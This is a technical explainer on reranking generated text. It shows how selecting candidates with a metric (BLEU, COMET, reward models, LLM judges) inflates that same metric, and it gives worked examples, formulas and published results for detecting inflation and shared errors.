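# Reranked text scored on the reranker's own metrics: how quality is overstated and how to check it

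## Reranking generated text and the scores used to judge it

A text generator, such as a chatbot or a translation system, can produce many different outputs for the same input. Reranking means generating several outputs, scoring each with a second model, called the reranker, and keeping the one with the highest score. The set of outputs the reranker chooses from is the candidate pool. Reranking is attractive because it doesn't require changing the generator. But if developers train the reranker to raise a particular automatic score and then report that same score, it will usually go up even where the text is no better.

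### From a user's message to one reply

*Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that works this way. The researchers trained it on conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. In one sample conversation, the bot offers to talk about movies or music, and the user answers "movies".

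The generator, a neural network that predicts a reply one word at a time, receives that answer together with the previous turn. It then runs beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial replies by one word at each step and keeps only the most probable. Yi and colleagues kept 15, so the pool holds 15 finished replies in order of probability. Without a reranker, the system would send the most probable reply, which here was "so do you". With a reranker, four small classifiers estimate whether each candidate is comprehensible, on topic, interesting and likely to make the user want to continue. The reranker combines those four estimates into a single score, and the system sends the candidate with the highest score, which here was "who would you want to talk". Neither reply is very good, but the reranker can choose only from the candidates the generator produced.

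Sampling is the other common way to fill a pool of candidates. The generator draws each word at random, with likelier words drawn more often. Nucleus sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, which excludes the least likely words. Sampled candidates tend to be more varied than those from beam search, but more of them are poor.

Generated text is reranked because the generator's own order, which is based on probability, is a poor guide to quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), a large comparison of ways to choose among candidate translations, cites earlier findings that translations get worse when the beam is very wide and that the most probable translation is often an empty string. In dialogue, the most probable replies tend to be bland and to fit almost any message.

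Best-of-n selection is the plainest form of reranking: generate n candidates, score each, keep the highest. Everything then depends on the score.

### Scores that need a reference answer

A reference-based metric compares an output with an answer written by a person or taken from a conversation log. In the example above, the recorded reply was "shall we chat about something else I love talking about music and movies".

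BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002, is the best known. It counts n-grams, meaning sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. (An output cannot earn extra credit by repeating a matching phrase.) A system could get high precision by writing very little, so the formula includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

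BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, compute BLEU for a machine translation of a sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami. The translation has 18 words, counting punctuation. Of these, 15 match one of four human translations, as do 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences, giving precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. The closest reference has the same length, so there is no length penalty, and BLEU is about 0.42. They then cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring words form no matching pair, and shuffle the pieces. One result, which begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm", has the same BLEU score. The eight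 pieces can be arranged in 40,320 orders, none of which scores lower than the original.

BLEU is a measure for a whole test set, with the counts summed over all sentences before the division. On a single reply, having no matches of one length, such as four-word sequences, makes the whole score zero. A reranker has to compare single replies, so developers commonly add one to the counts to avoid this. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues point out in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* that this fix leaves BLEU's other oddities in place.

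ROUGE comes from research on summarisation. In its basic form, ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output, rather than the share of the output's word pairs that appear in the reference. It still counts overlapping words, and a good reply may share none with the reference.

Learned metrics are designed to measure more than word overlap. COMET is a neural network that takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. Its developers trained a multilingual language model on human assessments of translations. Unlike BLEU, COMET can give credit for a paraphrase.

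Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can use a reference-based metric to choose an output even when no reference exists, by treating the other candidates as references. It scores each candidate by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, according to BLEU, COMET or another metric, and keeps the one with the highest average. The idea is that a translation close to most of the alternatives is probably a safe one. MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size.

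### Scores that need no reference

A reference-free metric uses only the input and the output, so it can score text while a live user waits, when no recorded answer exists. Quality estimators in translation are reference-free metrics. One example is COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference.

Reward models do a similar job for chatbots. Developers collect people's choices between two replies to the same prompt and train a network on them. The network takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, which should be higher for the sort of reply people chose.

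Distinct-2, a much cruder measure, is the number of different word pairs in a system's replies divided by the number of words in those replies. A bot that answers "i don't know" to a thousand messages has produced two different pairs in 3,000 words, for a Distinct-2 of about 0.0007. The measure detects that kind of repetition, but it doesn't take the user's message into account, and random words would score very well.

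A language model can also judge replies. It receives the conversation, one or two replies and written instructions, and returns a score or a preference between the two. The developer decides whether to supply a reference.

Human ratings are the closest thing to a direct measure of quality, and only some rating schemes use a reference. In the 2005 translation evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, judges first rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency, without a reference. They then looked at a reference and rated adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content the translation conveyed. For dialogue, Yi and colleagues asked people how coherent and engaging a reply was given the conversation so far, which requires no reference.

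### Three replies on which BLEU and a reader disagree

Suppose a user writes "my dog is sick", the recorded reply is "i am sorry to hear that about your dog", and the generator produces three candidates. The whole example is invented, including the reader's ratings, and BLEU here uses only single words and word pairs to keep the arithmetic short.

| Candidate reply | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Reader's rating (1–5) |
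| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i am happy to hear that about your dog | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1 |
| oh no what is wrong with your dog | 0.17 | 0.13 | 5 |
| i am sorry | 0.14 | 0.25 | 3 |

The "happy" reply matches eight of nine words and six of eight word pairs, so its BLEU is the square root of 8/9 × 6/8. The one wrong word lowers its BLEU only a little but ruins the reply for the reader. "i am sorry" has perfect precision, but it is three words long and the reference is nine, so its brevity penalty is e^(−2), or 0.14.

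A reranker that had learned to predict BLEU well would select the "happy" reply. BLEU is then the optimised metric, meaning an automatic score that the reranker learned to raise or that was used directly to select the output. The effect of selection is measured against the random-choice baseline, which is the average score of a candidate drawn at random from the same pool. Here, selection raises BLEU from a baseline of 0.37 to 0.82 but lowers the reader's rating from 3 to 1. Inflation is the part of a metric's increase that better quality does not explain, which in this case is the entire increase.

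The oracle choice is the candidate that actually scores best on a given measure. For BLEU it is the "happy" reply, and in the reader's judgment it is the question about the dog. Researchers use oracle choices as an upper limit on what a reranker could achieve with a given pool. A live chatbot can't make these choices because it has neither the recorded answer nor the reader's judgment.

The obvious precaution of checking a held-out metric, an automatic score used neither to train the reranker nor to choose the output, fails here. ROUGE-2 is held out, but it is also highest for the "happy" reply. This is a shared error, in which two metrics are wrong in the same way on the same outputs, so their scores match each other but not people's judgments.

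The 0.82 is correctly calculated and reproducible, but readers of the results draw the wrong inference from it. People treat BLEU as evidence of quality because researchers have found that the two correlate, mostly on outputs that nobody had selected for their BLEU. Selecting for BLEU favours candidates with high scores, whether or not quality is the reason for those scores, so the correlation may not hold for the selected outputs.

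In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, a 2025 study of translation, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this metric interference, which they define as using the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. An ordinary evaluation, M(x, h(x), r), applies a metric M to an input x, the system's output h(x) and a reference r. Under interference it becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r), because the output now depends partly on M′, which is either M itself or a metric correlated with it. Interference also affects language-model judges. When Pombal and colleagues used a judge called Prometheus 2 to choose among Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

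Selecting candidates by a metric can still be useful. In the human study in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, choosing candidates with good metrics usually gave better translations than plain beam search. A gain on the optimised metric may therefore be partly real, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone how much of it is.

### Two decades of tuning translation systems on BLEU

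This problem arose early in machine translation. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the standard way to fit a system to a chosen metric. Statistical translation systems of that period scored each candidate translation as a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent the English looked. Och's method searches for the weights under which the top-scoring candidates do best on the metric over a set of tuning sentences. Researchers usually tuned their systems on BLEU and then reported BLEU scores in the resulting papers.

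Three years later Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their main evidence was the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 NIST evaluation, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic, and most had tuned their weights on BLEU. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across all seven entries, and 87% when the human-edited entry was excluded. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for comparing similar systems but not very different ones. They still accepted it as a tuning target until a better metric was available.

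That advice may not be enough to make comparisons of a system with and without a reranker reliable, even though the two are about as similar as systems get. In 2008 Chiang and colleagues showed that BLEU could go wrong even between versions of one system. They let a Chinese-to-English system skip whole sentences, and it dropped 8–10% of its input with no significant loss of BLEU.

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned the same translation systems on many metrics in turn and scored each result on all the others. Systems did best on the type of metric they had been tuned on, often by wide margins. Human judges mostly saw much less of a difference. Of the 25 pairings they list, only three show a preference that is significant at the usual 5% level.

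Many researchers kept reporting BLEU alone despite these warnings. Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% reported no other automatic metric, according to the trade publication Slator.

Learned metrics have since taken over much of BLEU's role, both in choosing outputs and in scoring them. The organisers of WMT, the field's annual competition, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank with quality estimators or MBR decoding, and said that human evaluation would replace it. Entrants still use reranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) presents a new reranking method and argues for it on the grounds that it correlates better with human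 judgements than the usual metric-based selection methods.

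## Training a reranker to raise a metric

A reranker that selects for a reference-based metric such as BLEU has to estimate the score, because a live conversation has no recorded reply to compare the candidates with. Developers therefore compute the real scores on old conversations that have recorded replies, then train the reranker to reproduce the resulting order from the input and the candidates alone.

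### From pools to training pairs

The developer runs the generator on inputs that have references, producing a pool for each one. Development data, which the generator did not train on, is safer than training data. A generator does unusually well on text it has already seen, so its pools there may not resemble the ones it produces later. Yi and colleagues used development data. In *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Vulić and colleagues (2022) instead used the training dialogues of their chatbot, which handles tasks such as restaurant bookings.

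Training on candidates from the generator itself matters more. Hu and colleagues also tried a model that had learned to pick the true reply out of replies from other conversations. It succeeded 77% of the time, against 5% by chance. But when it reranked 20 candidates from the chatbot, BLEU was 17.1, compared with 18.0 without reranking. It is easy to tell a reply about a hotel from one about a train, but the candidates a chatbot generates for the same conversation are often nearly identical.

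Next, the developer scores every candidate against the reference with a version of the metric that works on single outputs. Only the order within a pool matters after that, as *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (2021) points out. A candidate with a BLEU of 0.2 is a good example if the rest of its pool scores 0.1.

The developer then forms pairs, each with a better and a worse candidate from the same pool. A pool of 15 candidates gives 105 pairs, and a pool of 1,000 gives almost 500,000. To limit the number, Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, drew 5,000 random pairs per sentence, discarded those whose scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. They cared more about separating good translations from bad ones than about ranking translations of similar quality.

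The last step is to train the reranker on the pairs, commonly with a max-margin ranking loss:

L = Σ max(0, m − [s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)])

The sum runs over all pairs. Here s(x, y) is the reranker's score for candidate y given input x, y⁺ is the candidate with the higher metric score, y⁻ is the one with the lower, and m is the margin. A pair adds nothing to the sum if s scores y⁺ above y⁻ by at least m. Otherwise it adds the amount by which the difference falls short of m. The reference is not an input to s and is used only to decide which candidate is y⁺.

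*SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021), a system for summarising news, increases the margin by 0.01 for each place separating two summaries in the ROUGE order, so the reranker has to score the best of 16 summaries at least 0.15 above the worst. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier instead of comparing pairs, labelling a candidate good if it was at least as close to the reference as the chatbot's default reply.

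### One pool of four candidates

This example returns to the user with the sick dog and adds a fourth candidate to the pool, "i am sorry to hear that". The recorded reply is still "i am sorry to hear that about your dog", and BLEU uses only single words and word pairs, as before. The reranker's scores are invented.

| | Candidate | BLEU | Reranker's score before | After one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
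| A | i am happy to hear that about your dog | 0.82 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| B | i am sorry to hear that | 0.61 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| C | oh no what is wrong with your dog | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| D | i am sorry | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a margin of 0.5, the six pairs give these losses:

| Pair (better first) | Lead before | Loss before | Lead after | Loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
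| A, C | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B, C | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B, D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, D | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.9 | | 0.5 |

Every pair with a loss above zero pushes its better candidate up and its worse candidate down by the same amount. A is the better candidate in three such pairs, so it gets three pushes up. B gets two up and one down, while C and D get two down each. If each push is worth 0.2, the scores move to the last column of the first table. (In real training the pushes act on the network's weights, so the scores can't move this independently.)

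The training worked as intended, reducing the loss from 2.9 to 0.5, and the reranker now ranks the whole pool in BLEU order. But it now sends A, which congratulates the user on their dog being sick, instead of C, which it would have sent before the step and which the reader liked best.

### Four ways a metric enters selection

The reranker works without references on test inputs, and the researchers use them only afterwards to compute BLEU. If BLEU has risen, the reranker has learned something about references that carries over to new inputs, and the gain in BLEU is real. Liu and Liu used this method to raise ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, from 44.4 to 46.7 on one news dataset. In *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021) gained up to 4 BLEU points over beam search.

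Training a reranker to raise a metric does not guarantee a gain on new sentences. In *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a translation model to predict the BLEU of its own outputs, without adding data or parameters. Reranking by these predictions did only slightly better than the usual ranking by probability. Hopkins and May expanded an Urdu-to-English system from 15 features to 2,250. BLEU rose from 20.4 to 21.6 on the tuning sentences but fell from 18.2 to 18.1 on the test sentences. Because a reranker trained this way can fail to raise the metric on unseen references, a gain there is meaningful.

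A reranker's gain in BLEU is real, but reading it as a gain in quality can overstate the result. Hu and colleagues' best reranker raised BLEU from 18.0 to 20.0, yet in comparisons by six people its replies won only 49.5% of the time against the chatbot's default replies. Another of their rerankers reached 19.6 BLEU and won 57.8% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, so the study doesn't establish that the two-point gain was worthless, but the gain was a poor guide to which replies people would choose. Hu and colleagues had trained these rerankers on a similarity score from a sentence encoder and used BLEU only to pick the settings. When they trained on BLEU itself, they got 20.3, and they warned that a score obtained that way might be artificially inflated.

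Selecting by a reference-free metric and then reporting the same metric is much worse as evidence. This is best-of-n selection with, for example, a reward model r:

ŷ = argmax r(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, n

The chosen candidate has the highest r in its pool, so it can't score below the pool's average on any input. The reported mean must therefore exceed the random-choice baseline unless all the candidates in every pool tie. A metric that assigned random numbers would produce the same kind of rise, so we can't learn anything from it, including whether the reranker works.

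Minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the other candidates stand in for the reference, chooses

ŷ = argmax (1/(n − 1)) Σ u(y, y′), with the sum over all y′ ≠ y in the pool

where the maximum runs over the candidates y in the pool, and the utility u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y against y′. The average is an estimate of how y would score against a reference drawn from the generator's own distribution. With BLEU as the utility, the four dog replies average 0.26, 0.29, 0.06 and 0.15, so the method picks B, "i am sorry to hear that". That is a decent reply, and its BLEU against the recorded answer is 0.61, compared with 0.43 for an average candidate. The word "happy" got no support from the rest of the pool.

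The effect of MBR decoding on the reported score depends on the metric. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reports that, in English-to-German experiments with a large model, using COMET as the utility raised COMET from 0.580 to 0.636 compared with beam search, but using BLEU lowered BLEU from 36.0 to 34.9. Pombal and colleagues found a similar difference from English to Chinese, where COMET rose by more than a point and BLEU fell by a tenth of a point. This is probably because BLEU depends heavily on the exact wording of the reference, and the candidates in the pool are worded differently from the human translation. A learned metric also favors certain features in a translation whatever the reference is, so a candidate that scores well for those features against 20 stand-in references will probably do so against the real one.

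Even so, matching the utility to the reported metric raises the score on that metric more than using other utilities does. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that no utility came out best on every metric, and that choosing a utility closely related to any one of the evaluation metrics could raise the score on that metric. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports the same bias across several variants of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in both summarisation and translation.

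Finally, oracle choice uses the references themselves. Hu and colleagues used it on development data to find the upper limit for their pools, and BLEU rose by 16.2 points. If such a number were presented as a system's result on test data, it would reflect leakage, meaning that information from the test references reached the selection. Milder leakage occurs when a developer uses test-set BLEU to pick the pool size or sampling threshold, or trains the reranker on conversations that reappear in the test set.

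Leakage and inflation are different faults, and a precaution against one does little about the other. Leakage makes the reported BLEU wrong, because the system won't score that well on new inputs. When a gain is inflated, the BLEU is correct and the system will keep scoring that well, but the text is not correspondingly better. Fresh test data exposes leakage, because the gain shrinks or disappears, but it doesn't expose inflation, because the gain remains. Keeping the training and test sets strictly separate therefore doesn't show whether a gain is inflated.

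### What predicts BLEU besides quality

The reranker doesn't have access to the reference, so it can at best rank candidates by how well they would match a typical reference for that input. Many traits that improve this match have little to do with whether the reply is good.

Length bias is the best documented problem. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) traced a length bias in Hopkins and May's method largely to adding one to BLEU's counts. A five-word output contains two four-word sequences, so if neither matches the reference, its smoothed precision is 1/3. A 20-word output contains 17, so with no matches it gets 1/18. Smoothing therefore raises the precision of short outputs much more, and the brevity penalty does not change to offset this. The way the method chooses training pairs may add to the bias. Very long candidates score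 badly, so they appear in many of the pairs with the largest score differences, and these pairs repeatedly train the ranker to prefer shorter output.

This bias lowers the system's score rather than inflating it, because BLEU over a whole test set penalises short output. Nakov and colleagues' repairs raised test BLEU by up to 0.65. The bias still shows how readily a ranker learns a length preference, and such a preference can also raise the score. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) measured wordiness as the number of English words per source word. They found that systems tuned on BLEU by Och's method reproduced the wordiness of their tuning references, with a correlation of 0.98. They note that wordiness is often a translator's stylistic choice, with no necessary link to fluency or adequacy. If the same translators wrote the test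 references, copying their wordiness raises BLEU.

Other metrics also have length preferences. METEOR, a word-matching metric, gives a lot of weight to recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, and longer outputs cover more. When Hu and colleagues trained a reranker on METEOR, that score rose from 35.6 to 40.0, while BLEU rose only from 18.0 to 18.2. They don't report reply lengths alongside those scores, but length would be the first thing to check. In summarisation, *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) found that MENLI, a metric based on whether one text logically follows from another, had a slight positive correlation with summary length.

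Frequent phrases are another easy source of matches. Suppose half the recorded replies in a booking system's log end with "is there anything else i can help with". A candidate with that ending matches eight words and seven word pairs half the time, whatever the user asked. A reranker that has to predict BLEU should favour such candidates, so the chatbot would end every turn with that question.

A reranker can also learn the style of whoever produced the references. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compares systems developed against standard German references with systems developed against paraphrases of them. The choice of references changed which components the developers kept, and tuning a reranker on each kind made the two systems differ more, as each moved closer to its own kind of reference. In the Alexa Prize dialogue data, the recorded replies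 came from other chatbots, so a reranker trained on them learns to pick replies that resemble those chatbots' output.

### Design choices that change the result

A larger candidate pool helps a reranker up to a point. Hu and colleagues beat the default reply with only three candidates, and their BLEU gains flattened after about ten. In the translation experiments of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, larger pools mostly raised COMET, but with the bigger translation models BLEU fell as the pools grew. Such disagreement between metrics is a warning sign, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger pool also makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's errors.

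*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a cleaner account for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. With many candidates, the chosen answer comes from the extreme top of the score distribution, so the result depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common there. If both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions and the wrong answers' scores vary more, wrong answers can dominate the extreme top even though right answers score higher on average. A reranker can then look good with 10 candidates and get steadily worse as the number grows to 1,000.

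The less the candidates differ, the less a reranker can gain by choosing among them. On a second booking dataset, Hu and colleagues' generator produced 10.4 distinct replies per 20 samples, compared with 17.8 on the main one, and the BLEU gain was 0.5 points instead of 2.0. Liu and Liu also gained less on a dataset of one-sentence summaries, where candidates can differ less. But sampling for variety can also hurt results. In the translation study, most rerankers that drew on completely unrestricted samples did worse than plain beam search.

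The patterns a reranker can find depend on its inputs. Hu and colleagues got 20.0 BLEU from a network that processed the conversation and the reply together, and 15.4 from one that encoded them separately. Richer input lets a reranker predict the metric better, including the parts of the metric unrelated to quality. A reranker given only a few quality estimates can predict less of the metric, whether or not that part reflects quality, but it can still inherit any length preference in those estimates.

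Overlap between the reranker's training data and the evaluator's is harder to spot because the two are nominally different metrics. Pombal and colleagues attribute the strong correlations among learned translation metrics to similar training data and architectures, which makes shared errors likely. In the English-to-Russian test of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, choosing by COMET-QE alone raised COMET from beam search's 0.536 to 0.621, while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25 out of 5. Choosing by a weighted sum of COMET-QE, three other quality estimators and the generator's own probability, with the weights tuned to raise COMET, raised it further, to 0.644, but the human rating was 3.65, about the same as for beam search. The other inputs probably offset COMET-QE's scores on some of the translations it had overrated.

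## Calculating how much selection alone raises a score

The rise in score from selection alone depends mostly on the number of candidates, so a developer can calculate it before running any test. With a few correlations, the developer can use the same calculation to predict how much quality and a held-out metric should rise.

### The expected maximum of n draws

Each candidate in a pool of n has a reranker score S, a metric score M and a true quality Q. We measure each of the three in standard deviations (SD) from its pool average, so a random candidate averages zero on each. We also assume that the three are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average of any one changes linearly with any other.

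Let m(n) be the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve:

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. It gives 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.74 for 15, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the first few candidates bring most of the gain. (The common approximation √(2 log n) is poor for small pools. For 15 candidates it gives 2.33.)

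Choosing the highest S therefore raises S by m(n) SD on average. To get the effect on quality, split Q into a part that follows S and a part that doesn't:

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where ρ is the correlation between S and Q, and Z is independent of S. Choosing by S has no effect on Z, which still averages zero, so the chosen candidate's quality averages ρ × m(n). The same argument works for the metric:

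gain in M = corr(S, M) × m(n)

gain in Q = corr(S, Q) × m(n)

Suppose the same metric is used as both S and M, and it correlates 0.3 with quality. With a pool of 15 candidates, as in Yi and colleagues' chatbot, selection raises the metric by 1.74 SD and quality by 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52 SD. The chosen reply would score higher on the metric than one newly generated candidate 15 times out of 16, but it would be better only about 65% of the time.

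If the metric is quality plus independent noise on the same scale, a correlation of 0.3 means that quality supplies 9% of the metric's variance. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derive in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that when both parts are normal, this fraction, σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_noise²), is also the real share of the gain, so the other 91% is inflation. Dividing 0.52 by 1.74 would overstate the real share at 30%, because the two numbers are in different units.

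A trained reranker predicts the metric imperfectly, which makes the effect of selection on quality harder to infer. Suppose the reranker's score S correlates 0.5 with the metric, which still correlates 0.3 with quality. Selection then raises the metric by 0.87 SD. If S is related to quality only through the metric, its correlation with quality is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and quality rises by 0.26 SD. But the reranker may have learned mainly the part of the metric that reflects quality, or mainly the part that doesn't. The two correlations allow any value of corr(S, Q) from −0.68 to 0.98, so the same 0.87 SD metric gain could accompany anything from a 1.17 SD fall in quality to a 1.69 SD rise.

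The formula assumes n separate draws, but real pools contain duplicates. On one of Hu and colleagues' datasets, 20 samples contained about ten distinct replies, so m(10) = 1.54 is probably more accurate there than m(20) = 1.87. Multiplying a gain in SDs by the metric's typical SD within a pool converts it to points. If that SD is 0.10 for BLEU on single replies, a gain of 1.74 SD is 0.17. This is an average over single replies, and BLEU for a whole test set will only roughly follow it.

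### A held-out metric with the same errors

If a held-out metric H also correlates 0.3 with quality and the original metric M still selects from 15 candidates, H rises by corr(M, H) × 1.74 SD. H's correlation with quality doesn't appear in this formula.

If M and H are related only through quality, their correlation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and H rises by 0.16 SD. If they also make many of the same errors, their correlation might be 0.75, and H would then rise by 1.30 SD, about eight times as much, although quality rises by 0.52 SD in both cases. The second case is plausible, since Pombal and colleagues found strong correlations among learned translation metrics.

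| Candidates | Selecting metric | Quality | Held-out, independent errors | Held-out, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 2.43 |

A smaller gain on the held-out metric can therefore be more trustworthy than a larger one. When the metrics' errors are independent, dividing the held-out gain by that metric's correlation with quality recovers the quality gain. Here 0.16/0.3 is about 0.53 SD, which matches the actual gain of 0.52 SD within rounding. When the errors are shared, the same division gives 4.3 SD, which is impossible because always picking the candidate with the highest true quality would gain only 1.74 SD.

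This gives a partial test for shared error. Under the linear model, quality alone can't raise the held-out metric by more than 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52 SD, so any larger rise must include shared error, but a smaller rise may include it too. For example, if the two metrics correlated at 0.25, the held-out metric would rise by 0.43 SD, which would look like a quality gain of 1.45 SD when the true gain was still 0.52 SD.

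A real held-out gain is also easy to miss when there are few prompts. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is about 0.10 SD, so a rise of 0.16 SD is hard to distinguish from no rise. With 1,000 prompts, the error falls to about 0.03 SD.

### Correlation within a pool and across prompts

Every correlation above compares candidates for the same prompt. People who validate metrics often report the correlation across all outputs for all prompts, which is the wrong input here because it also reflects how much prompts differ in difficulty. For example, a metric that gives every reply to an easy message 0.9 and every reply to a hard one 0.4 may correlate well with quality overall, but candidates for the same message all tie, so selecting with it is the same as choosing at random.

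Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this matters. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate replies each and a reference label for the quality of every reply. A GPT-5 judge scored each reply from 0 to 100, and the highest score won. Landesberg measured the result as recovery:

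recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_oracle − Q_random)

Q_judge is the average label of the replies the judge chose, Q_random is the average label expected from choosing at random, and Q_oracle is the average label of the best reply in each pool. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does only as well as random choice and 100% for one that always picks the best reply.

The judge's correlation with the labels was 0.47 overall, which many developers would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts. It picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and its recovery was 21.0%.

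The overall figure was higher because differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. These numbers imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A metric that returned only each prompt's average label would have an overall correlation of 0.90 with the labels but a recovery of zero.

The linear model makes a simple prediction here. The judge gains ρ × m(n) and the oracle gains m(n), so recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation ρ. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

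| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the prediction for all five. The match is worse on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. It is also worse in a pilot that drew all four candidates from one generator, which is how most rerankers work. The correlation there was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%, but the pilot had only 24 prompts, so its recovery figure could easily be far off.

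Ties explain part of the main judge's poor result. It used only about 20 distinct scores, and two replies to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two replies directly removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on pools of two. But on pools of four, having GPT-4.1-mini compare every pair lowered its recovery from 26% to 12%, and GPT-5 also did worse with pairwise comparison in a smaller pilot. Rescaling the scores to match the labels better raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling keeps the candidates in the same order.

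The labels are only estimates of quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, and this probably makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The oracle choice is the reply with the highest label, so any noise in the labels inflates its score, just as selecting on a metric inflates the score on that metric. The 21% is therefore a share of a gain that may be inflated.

Correlation across whole systems is even less informative about selection, because a metric can rank systems well and still rank the candidates within a pool badly. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes earlier findings that ROUGE scores agree well with human judgements of which summarisation systems are better. But on 2,500 human-rated summaries of 500 news articles, the scores could hardly be used to identify the individual summaries that people liked.

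To estimate the right correlation, a developer needs quality ratings for several candidates per prompt. The developer subtracts each pool's average from the scores and from the ratings, then correlates what remains. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of rated replies, rating more replies per prompt generally predicted best-of-n results better than rating more prompts. The candidates should also resemble those the reranker will choose from. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each pool, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the good replies apart.

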